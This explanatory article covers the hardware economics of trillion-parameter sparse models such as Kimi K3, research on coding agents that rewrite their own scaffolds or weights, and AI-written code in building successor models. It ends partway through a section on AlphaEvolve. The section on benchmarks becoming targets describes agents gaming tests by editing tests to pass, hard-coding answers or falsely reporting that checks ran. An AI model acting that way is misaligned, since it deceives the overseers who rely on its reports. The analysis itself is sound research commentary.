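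GLaM was more successful. It beat GPT-3, OpenAI's dense model with 175 billion parameters, on average across 29 tasks, and took about a third of the energy to train. But GPT-3 was already 18 months old, and GLaM needed nearly seven times as many parameters to beat it.

By 2025, developers were training trillion-parameter models on far more tokens per parameter than before. Switch-C was trained on roughly half a trillion tokens, or about 0.3 per parameter, and GLaM on about 0.5 per parameter. The ratio was 15 for Kimi K2, 20 for Ling-1T and 26 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. At Switch-C's ratio, most of its 2,048 experts per layer were probably trained on too little text to be worth storing.

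The training text also improved. Ant Group raised the share of reasoning material in Ling-1T's training text from 32% to 46% during training, and credits its mathematics and code collections with a 5% to 8% average gain on reasoning tests. Moonshot AI had a language model rewrite good texts in different styles, so that K2 could learn the same facts without seeing the same words again. In a test with an early version of K2, training ten times on the original text gave a score of 23.8% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%.

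Experts also became smaller, and models used more of them at once. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) tested this design in models of about 2 billion parameters. Models with 63 small routed experts and one shared expert per layer did about as well as GShard-style models with 16 large experts per layer and 1.5 times as many expert parameters.

The biggest difference may be in the training after pretraining. In 2021, this meant little more than adapting a model to one task at a time. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K3's developers used reinforcement learning to train nine complete specialist versions of the model, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. They then trained a final model on its own attempts, rewarding it for choosing tokens to which the matching specialist also assigned a high probability. Training and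 evaluation used 51 million separate virtual machines in which the model could run commands.

### Storing and running Kimi K3

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 1.4 terabytes. The real figure is somewhat higher because only the routed experts use 4 bits. K3 stores other parts, including attention and the shared experts, at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks AI hardware. The 4-bit format also adds a scaling factor for every group of 32 weights, which raises its average to 4.25 bits per weight.

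K3's routed experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, which take 1.45 terabytes at 4.25 bits each. If the other 56 billion parameters take 16 bits each, they add 0.11 terabytes, for a total of about 1.56 terabytes.

That total determines which machines can run the model. A common AI server has eight chips. With NVIDIA's B200 chips, which have up to 192 gigabytes of memory each, the server has 1.54 terabytes, slightly too little. With the newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, it has 2.3 terabytes. In *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (2026), SemiAnalysis reports that in its own tests K3 fit on one B300 server but not on one B200 server.

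The same arithmetic is a useful check on claims about other models. For example, akmaier writes that a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can run MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which stores its parameters at 8 bits each. The parameters alone would take about 1.02 terabytes, but the server has only 0.64 terabytes of memory.

K3 needs little arithmetic for its size. By the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter, one token takes about 208 billion FLOP, which eight B300 chips can do in less than 10 microseconds. But the chips also have to read the active parameters, about 137 gigabytes, from memory. At 8 terabytes per second for each chip, this takes about 2.1 milliseconds, more than 200 times as long as the arithmetic. A server that writes one answer at a time therefore leaves nearly all of its computing capacity idle.

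### Moving tokens between chips

Expert parallelism means spreading the experts over many chips. The tests in *FreeBalance* (2026) used a small example, a Qwen model with 128 experts per layer on eight chips. Each chip held 16 experts from every layer, and each expert took up 9 megabytes. In a typical arrangement, a token goes through a layer like this:

1. The chip that is handling the token's conversation runs attention and the router, which picks the experts.
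2. The program looks up which chips hold those experts and sends each of them a copy of the token's list of numbers.
3. Each receiving chip groups the arriving tokens by expert and runs each expert on its whole group.
4. The chips send the results back.
5. The original chip multiplies the results by the router's weights, adds them up and starts the next layer.

In K3 the list has 3,584 numbers and takes about 7 kilobytes. Sending it to 16 experts and back in each of 92 sparse layers can create up to 21 megabytes of traffic for a single token. K3's training software reduces this by sending only one copy to a chip that holds several of the chosen experts. That helps less when the experts are spread out, since 16 experts chosen at random across 64 chips would be on about 14 different chips.

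The traffic limits speed in two ways. The first is delay, because a layer can't start until the previous layer's results are back. Every token needs 92 round trips. If each of the 184 one-way trips took 20 microseconds, they would add 3.7 milliseconds per token, however fast the chips were.

The second is the capacity of the links. SemiAnalysis derives the ratio of traffic time to computing time for large batches:

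traffic time / computing time = (P × F) / (6 × m × B) × (1 − 1/E)

P is the number of bytes sent for each number in the list, counting both directions. F is the chip's speed in FLOP per second, B is the speed of its links in bytes per second, m is the expert's inner width, and E is the number of chips. An expert has three d × m weight matrices, where d is the length of the list, so it does 6 × d × m FLOP per token. The chip sends d × P bytes per token, so d cancels out. The last factor is the share of tokens whose expert is on a different chip.

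Suppose a chip does 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and its links carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, roughly what NVIDIA's fastest systems offer. With 64 chips, K3's inner width of 3,072 and 2 bytes per number each way, the traffic takes about 1.2 times as long as the arithmetic, so the chips can overlap most of it with computing. At 100 gigabytes per second, a more typical speed between separate servers, the traffic takes about 10.7 times as long as the arithmetic, and the chips are idle most of the time.

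Compressing the list, as K3 does, reduces the traffic and the arithmetic by the same factor, so it doesn't change this ratio. The compression let Moonshot AI double the number of active experts from K2's 8 to 16 without increasing traffic per layer, because the lists are half as long. Wider experts improve the ratio, which would be 1.8 in the same example with K2's inner width of 2,048. SemiAnalysis suggests this advantage is why K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several other recent models use a width of 3,072.

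These estimates assume that every chip receives the same number of tokens, which balancing methods alone don't guarantee. K3's training software evens out the load at every step by copying an overloaded expert's weights to a less busy chip, so the two copies share its tokens. According to codepointer, every chip then processes exactly the same number of tokens.

### Why serving needs large batches

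Operators avoid wasting computing capacity by serving many conversations at once. Each conversation contributes one token per step, and the chips read an expert's weights once for all the tokens routed to it. When a dense model serves 64 conversations, they all use every weight, so the amount of weight data read per token falls 64-fold. Sharing is much less effective in a sparse model because the conversations use different experts.

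K3 uses 16 of 896 experts, so on average an expert gets one token for every 56 in the batch. If the router's choices were even and independent, the sharing would look like this:

| Conversations at once | Different experts read per layer | Tokens per expert read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 120 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 613 | 1.7 |
| 1,024 | 896 | 18 |
| 4,096 | 896 | 73 |

With 64 conversations, the chips must read more than two thirds of K3's experts in every layer and use each for fewer than two tokens. The savings become large only when hundreds or thousands of people use the model at once.

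Measurements on a smaller model show how much batching can save. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) tested a model with 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters on four older AMD accelerators:

| Requests at once | Output tokens per second, all users | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 89 |
| 32 | 1,042 | 33 |
| 64 | 1,327 | 21 |

With 64 requests at once, the same hardware produced 15 times as much text as it did for a single user, so each token cost about a fifteenth as much. But each user waited more than four times as long for an answer, and most of the saving came from the first 32 requests.

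Reading a prompt takes less computing time per token than writing an answer because the model can process many prompt tokens at once. In the same tests, the system read prompts of about 8,000 tokens at 7,000 to 10,400 tokens per second, even with few users. Kimi's prices for K3 reflect this difference. It charges $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

Memory limits the batch size, because each conversation takes up some of it. The model stores attention's intermediate results for all the text so far, so that it doesn't have to reprocess that text for every new token. For K3, codepointer calculates at least 222 megabytes per conversation plus about 28 kilobytes per token. At 142,000 tokens, the median input in SemiAnalysis's recordings of AI coding sessions, that comes to about 4.2 gigabytes.

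In SemiAnalysis's tests on an eight-chip B300 server, K3's weights left room for only 3.25 million tokens of stored text. Throughput stopped rising above eight simultaneous requests, where the server kept discarding stored results and recomputing them. It found the text it needed in memory less than 10% of the time, but could have reached 95% with enough room. As the table above shows, with eight conversations almost every expert the chips read serves just one token.

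Kimi recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators joined by fast links. One way to see why is to spread the experts over 64 B300 chips, 14 per layer on each chip, and give every chip a full copy of the remaining parameters. The experts take about 23 gigabytes per chip and the copy 111, leaving about 154 gigabytes for stored text. That is enough for some 37 conversations of 142,000 tokens on each chip, or nearly 2,400 in total, and each expert would then serve about 42 tokens per step. (This is an upper limit, since the software also needs working memory.)

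Eight separate servers would also have 64 chips in total, but each server would have to store every expert and could use them only for its own conversations. The links between chips matter as much as the number of chips, because traffic over an ordinary network could cancel out the gain from the larger batch.

The hardware requirements also limit who benefits from open trillion-parameter models. Anyone can download K3, but to run it, a small company with a dozen users would need a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and would use very little of its capacity. The company would probably pay less per token to an operator with thousands of customers.

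### Does size predict capability?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. OpenAI said in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it was withholding the number of parameters, and the widely repeated figure of about 1.8 trillion comes from unconfirmed leaks. Leaked figures are weak evidence and may not distinguish total from active parameters. Kimi acknowledged at K3's release that the model was less capable overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders can't tell whether those models are larger.

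Open models allow a better test. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models independently, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. On version 4.1, codepointer reports a score of 57.1 for K3. The next-highest open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 51.1. GLM-5.2 appears to be about the same size as GLM-5, the first model in that series, which has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active.

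| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score (version 4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 57.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | about 744 billion | about 40 billion | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | below 51.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | below 51.1 |

The largest of these models did best, but the smallest came second, ahead of one with more than twice as many parameters. Active parameter counts don't match the ranking either. Four models are too few to measure a correlation, and open models overtake one another within months, so this ranking describes only the summer of 2026.

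K3's lead isn't good evidence for the effect of size either. It was newer than most of its rivals and had a different form of attention, better training text and a great deal of reinforcement learning. A developer that can afford to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model can usually afford more of everything else that makes a model capable. Experiments that change only the number of experts show that larger models reach a lower pretraining loss, but differences between developers can easily outweigh that gain.

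DeepSeek's models are a closer comparison because the same company built them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro after pretraining, although it uses only 8 or 16 billion parameters per token and V4-Pro uses 49 billion. V4.1-Flash also had the lowest prediction error on every set of held-out text. It was trained on more varied material, including images, which probably explains part of the improvement. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, on the models before any reinforcement learning.

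The Korean model A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, fewer than any of the four models in the table. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report*, it outperformed the open models its developers compared it with on two mathematics tests and one test of tool use. It trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, fewer than its predecessor, and its developers credit better-selected text for its performance. Developers tend to highlight the tests on which their model does well, so these results are evidence of particular skills rather than overall capability.

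A large model can score badly because of how it was tested. akmaier contrasts MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 35.7% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing errors in real software, with Kimi K2's 65.8%. But only K2 could use tools to search files and run tests, so the 30-point gap doesn't show which model writes better code.

Comparing versions of the same model can show progress without a change in size. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its March 2025 version scored 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of these problems, in the comparison published with K2. By August 2025, DeepSeek had trained the model further and released it as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the same number of parameters and scored 66.0% when working as an agent. Differences in test set-up may account for some of the 27-point rise.

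## Agents that rewrite their own code

A self-rewriting agent edits the code of its own scaffold, the program around its language model, and keeps the edits that pass a test.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, write an agent as (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. Self-rewriting agents usually change only Σ. The model stays frozen, so the agent learns to make better use of abilities the model already has. A system can also change θ, either by writing new training data and leaving the rest to an ordinary training run, or by editing the weights directly. (Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, edits other programs rather than its own scaffold.)

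### From proof to testing

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goal. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build such a self-rewriting program until capable language model agents appeared.

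It is hard to prove in advance that a change to an agent's code will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that lets an agent run tests on its code. Whether this seemingly obvious improvement helps depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. The paper's system therefore tests each change on a benchmark.

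A benchmark score is a much weaker guarantee than a proof, because it covers only the sampled tasks and depends partly on luck. An agent that can solve half of all similar tasks could easily score 6 percentage points above or below 50% on a random sample of 60. A system that favors high scorers will therefore favor some agents that were only lucky.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one deliberately simple agent. It consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. This agent is the first entry in an archive, which grows in rounds:

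1. The program picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise with its benchmark score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but they never reach zero.
2. The parent analyzes the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and adds the feature to its own code. The result is a child agent.
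4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which shows whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scored lower than its parent. The program discards all other children.

The last rule makes the archive useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

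After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the exercises. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The edits were the kind a human engineer might make. The first agent could only view or overwrite a whole file, while later agents could view selected lines and replace specific text. Later agents also tried a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. Repeated attempts use more compute per task, so part of the gain probably came from running the same model more often.

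Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, the original agent wrote all the edits, so improvements to later agents never affected the editing. Scores rose early on but soon leveled off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always edited the latest working version, so a bad edit made every later improvement harder. Both controls did worse than the full system on both benchmarks, which suggests that self-modification and the archive each contributed.

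### What later systems changed

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses which agent to edit next by how well each agent's clade performs, a term from biology for an individual and all its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 9 of 30, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 21 of 30. A's clade has solved 15 of 40 tasks and B's has solved 25 of 40, so HGM will usually edit B next.

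The choice is partly random, so that agents with little evidence also get a chance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the distribution from which HGM draws a number for each agent:

Beta(κ(1 + successes), κ(1 + failures))

The successes and failures are counted across the whole clade, and a larger κ makes the draws less random. With κ = 1, the draws average 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B.

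*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, GEA, that shares experience between branches of the archive. In the DGM, a useful tool that appears in one branch stays there. GEA selects two parents at a time and gives both the combined record of their code changes, failed tasks and logs. The researchers identified nine tools that had driven the improvements. GEA's best agent had eight of them, while the best agent from their version of the DGM had five, because the other four had appeared in separate branches.

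GEA's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 71.0%, but not all of the gain came from the scaffold. Two thirds of the way through, the researchers replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their version of the DGM switched models in the same way and reached 56.7%, so the 14-point difference is a better measure of how much sharing contributed. Each SWE-bench run cost about $13,000, mostly for testing the agents.

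The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) picks parents the same way HGM does but gives the agent more evidence for each edit. Earlier systems usually show an agent one failed attempt at one task. MGM can also show the agent its own attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. Suppose a task requires five features of the scaffold to work, and the agent fails because one of them is faulty. An edit to one of the five at random has a one in five chance of targeting the faulty one. Suppose the agent also fails a second task that shares only two of these required features. If both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in one of those two, and the chance rises to one in two.

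Agents evidently don't need a trillion-parameter model to improve by rewriting their own code. MGM raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sparse model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token.

Ren and colleagues' ELITE agent, from November 2026, changes more of the loop, because it never tests candidates on benchmark tasks. In each generation, it works as follows:

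1. The agent examines its own code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
2. It implements each improvement separately, starting from the same parent.
3. Automatic checks reject versions that don't run or that changed files they shouldn't have.
4. The agent compares the remaining versions and looks for changes that complement, duplicate or contradict one another.
5. It writes a new version that combines the compatible changes. This version replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks.

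In one case, one of the seven versions could report when a command had failed, another could read very long outputs, and the combined version could do both.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software problems. All three systems started from the same scaffold and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages of three runs:

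| System | Score before | Score after | Tests of candidates on tasks | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 60.0% | 86.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 60.0% | 88.3% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 60.0% | 85.6% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE did nearly as well in much less time and for much less money, although testing gave slightly higher scores on the benchmark that guided the search. Without the automatic checks, the final agent scored 59.4%, no better than the starting agent.

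### Changing the training data or the weights

SEAL, a system that Adam Zweiger and colleagues presented in June 2025, changes the model itself rather than its scaffold. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model writes its own training data and then trains on it, with gradient descent determining how the weights change.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint by Fan, He and colleagues posted on 16 November 2026, describes a model that changed its weights without any training. The model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In a session, it had access to its weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. It could write code to read and change the weights, inspect its internal calculations, and run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare answers with and without an edit. The software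 blocked gradients and optimizers. After the model finished an edit, the software tested the edit once on reserved practice problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew it.

In eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The researchers tested the edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each problem. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. The other two raised it by 4.0 and 0.5 points, though the 0.5-point gain could be chance.

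Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The model never built on an earlier edit, so these gains don't accumulate. Fan and colleagues write in their abstract that each edit improved on the last and that accuracy only rose over the eight sessions. The three gains did come in increasing order, but that would happen one time in six if the order were random.

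The best edit increased one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in all the layers that use linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. This seems mainly to have helped the model stop. Before the edit, Qwen3.5 often got stuck in a loop until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, and it once repeated the same sentence 549 times. After the edit, fewer answers reached the limit. The edit probably let the model finish problems it could already solve, rather than teaching it new mathematics.

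Earlier work at MIT supports this interpretation. The Rio Times reports that MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra stopped that model from repeating itself endlessly, but it could not improve one of Google's small models, which rarely repeated itself.

Fan and colleagues also claim that self-editing emerges with scale, because the 2-, 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 failed. The smallest made no edit, and the other two added random noise that ruined their answers. But the 27-billion-parameter model also failed under the smaller models' token limit, withdrawing its edit. It succeeded in sessions that stated a limit of 4,096 tokens, which left time for more tests. The comparison shows that the larger model was better at recognizing a bad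 edit, but it is weaker evidence that only the larger model could find a good one.

A repair task separates the models more clearly. The researchers took a copy of each model and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with strong noise. They told the intact model only that some values were corrupt. The 27-billion-parameter model found the damaged matrix, which contained a weight 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. This raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so capping the other 19 reduced the gain. The smaller models repaired nothing.

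The paper had not been through peer review by 26 November, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

### Do the gains build on one another?

A rising score doesn't by itself show that earlier improvements make later ones easier or larger, since a series of unrelated improvements would also raise it.

In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues analyzed in detail, most of the gain came from the first accepted update, which raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The other four together added 5 points, with two setbacks along the way. The slowdown may reflect the test as much as the agent, because only 11 of the 60 tasks remained unsolved after the first update, and those were presumably the hardest.

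The gains came more gradually when ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. A simple starting agent may have a few serious defects that a single update can fix, whereas an established one has few left. Neither run shows improvements getting larger over time, but a score that can't exceed 100% is a poor way to detect such a trend.

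The improvements often transfer to other models. Zhang and colleagues took the scaffold that the DGM had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested it on SWE-bench with two other models, alongside the original scaffold:

| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The same scaffold added four times as many points with one model as with the other, so its value depends heavily on the model. Weng and colleagues also found that GEA's best scaffold beat the original with every GPT and Claude model they tried. MGM's scaffold reached 96.9% on Polyglot with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but that model is much larger than the one MGM started with, so the score alone doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

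Transfer to other benchmarks is less reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original agent's Polyglot score, from 14.2% to 28.9%. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. Ren and colleagues later tested agents that had evolved on SWE-bench Pro, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout:

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
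|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The DGM and HGM had gained more than 26 points on SWE-bench Pro, but almost none of that gain carried over. With Qwen-3.7-Plus as the model, however, both gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and HGM gained 8 on Polyglot. The 2025 agents may have transferred better because they started with such poor editing tools that fixing them helped everywhere. ELITE's advantage is plausible, since no benchmark score guided its edits, but its own developers reported the result, and it rests on a few tasks. The scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests subsets of 50 tasks, so a gain of 9.3 points would mean four or five more tasks solved.

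The most important question is whether an improved agent is also better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that programs better should also edit itself better, because editing its own scaffold is a programming task. Their control experiment supports this, since progress slowed when the original agent wrote all the edits.

There are also reasons to expect the effect to be limited. The scores measure how well agents fix bugs in other people's software, not how well they find good changes to their own design. HGM judges agents by their descendants, which makes sense only if these two abilities can differ. The DGM's agents also can't change how the program picks parents or maintains the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, some later systems, such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, do let agents edit the procedure that produces the edits.

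The largest limit is that the model is frozen. However good the scaffold becomes, the same model has to come up with the next idea and write the code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training scripts to train a better model. They did not try this because training takes a great deal of compute. Retraining would also lose the main practical advantage of scaffold editing, which is that a new version can be tested as soon as the code runs.

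### When the benchmark becomes the target

A system that creates many agents and reports the best score tends to overstate its progress. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 50%, and each attempted its own random set of 60 tasks, the best score would be about 65% on average, by luck alone. The effect is smaller when all the agents attempt the same tasks, and the DGM reduces it further by testing its best agents on more tasks.

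Even so, some of this inflation appears in the DGM's Polyglot results. On the 50 tasks used to evaluate agents during the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but the best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225 tasks. That total includes the 50, so the agent must have solved roughly 29% of the rest. The original agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks weren't easier to begin with. Most of the improvement was real, but over a third of the 24-point gain did not carry over to the remaining tasks.

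In a more direct test, Ren and colleagues made a version of ELITE that tested its seven candidates on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in each round and kept the highest scorer, instead of combining their changes. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, higher than any of the three main systems, but it scored 62.0% on Polyglot, lower than the initial agent. This was a single run, but the result is what one would expect if selection favored changes that suit one particular test.

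An agent can also raise its score without doing the task. It might edit the tests so that they always pass, hard-code the expected answers or report that it has run checks when it hasn't. If the grader misses these tricks, a loop that selects on scores keeps them and later agents inherit them. Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach prevents the crudest versions, but it doesn't help when a wrong solution happens to pass the tests. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments, kept a record of every change and found no sign of malicious behavior. They warn that repeated self-editing could amplify any gap between what a benchmark rewards and what people want.

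The benchmarks have errors. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because human reviewers had filtered out unsolvable tasks, but OpenAI's audits in 2026 found faulty tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. These tasks can't easily explain a rise from 20% to 50%, because the agents faced the same faults before and after. They matter more for high scores and small differences. If a test rejects correct solutions, an agent can pass it only by meeting the test's arbitrary requirements, and selection will favor agents that do. HGM's lead over ELITE on SWE-bench Pro is 2.7 points, or fewer than two tasks out of 60, so a couple of faulty tasks could reverse their order.

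## AI-written code in the development of the next model

An agent that edits its own scaffold still depends on the same frozen model. In a wider loop, developers use code written by one model to build its successor, which then writes better code for the model after it. The code may control the chips or run training and research experiments. People still choose the goals, review the changes and decide when to train the next model.

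This loop is years old if any contribution from AI counts. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that developers have long used each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes a stricter version in which AI autonomously designs its own successor, then the one after that. Current practice is somewhere between the two.

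The loop has four steps:

1. A model writes or improves code.
2. Researchers, or agents working for them, use the code to run experiments.
3. Some experiments lead to better methods, such as a faster program or a training recipe that needs less compute.
4. Developers use these methods to train a successor, which is better at the first three steps.

A large gain at one step can shrink at the next, because coding is only part of research. Suppose coding takes up a share p of the time between an idea and a tested result, and AI makes the coding s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of:

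1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a computer gains from one faster part, and the same formula applies to AI research. If coding takes 30% of research time and becomes ten times faster, research becomes 1.37 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times faster. This calculation is based on researchers doing the same work in the same order, so it can understate the benefit. Faster coding also lets them try experiments they would otherwise have skipped.

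Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could limit the loop when code is plentiful. Agents may lack the judgment for some parts of research, which people would then have to do. Running the agents, doing experiments and training the successor all require chips, and training also requires good data.

### How much code the models write

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code accepted into the company's codebase, so the figure excludes discarded drafts. But Claude's share of the code can rise without saving anyone any work. If engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added four times that amount, its share would be 80%. The extra code might be valuable, or it might be tests and small tools that nobody would have bothered to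 write by hand.

A randomized trial is a better way to measure time saved. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

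The slowdown probably doesn't apply to current tools. When METR ran a similar trial with the tools of late 2025, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and leaving out the tasks where AI helps most makes the measured gain too small. The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured in the first trial is still a good reason to be cautious about surveys that ask researchers how much faster AI makes them.

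More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software, either. According to a 2026 article from MIT Sloan, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A laboratory may do better, since an experiment can be useful without becoming a product. But someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

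### Agents at work in the laboratories

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research tasks rather than lines of code. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist that collects such figures, Claude at least collaborated with the researchers on more than 90% of the tasks. About 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform.

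The 26% figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. The rise is less uncertain, because a consistently generous rater would have inflated the February figure too. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how much each task matters. If Claude leads the routine quarter of the work and people do the part that determines whether a new model is better, the next model will arrive only slightly sooner.

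OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". According to ABC News, the system works under human direction on clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People still have to decide what is worth studying and define the tasks. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, so the word "automated" overstates how independently the system works.

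According to therandomarchivist, by August agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every day a human worked. Runtime is a poor measure of output, since an agent that works all day on a failed approach adds as much runtime as one that solves the problem. OpenAI has also reported that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding rose a hundredfold. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but its current size can't be calculated from the increase alone.

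Cunningham and colleagues also ask laboratories for data on how fast their internal algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running models, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic's index comes closest to measuring the last of these, but it counts tasks, and many research tasks don't lead to an advance.

### AlphaEvolve

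AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is one of the clearest cases of a model improving the software behind its successors. It uses Gemini, Google's language model, to search for better versions of a program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *AlphaEvolve*:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores each version.
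2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt together with their scores.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the code. A small, fast model supplies many ideas and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The system applies each change and runs the evaluator, often starting with easy tests to eliminate bad versions cheaply.
5. Good versions go into the database, which also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach.

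The loop then starts again at step 2. It works only where a program can score the result. The engineers choose what to improve.

One target was Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processor is idle, which wastes the processor. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

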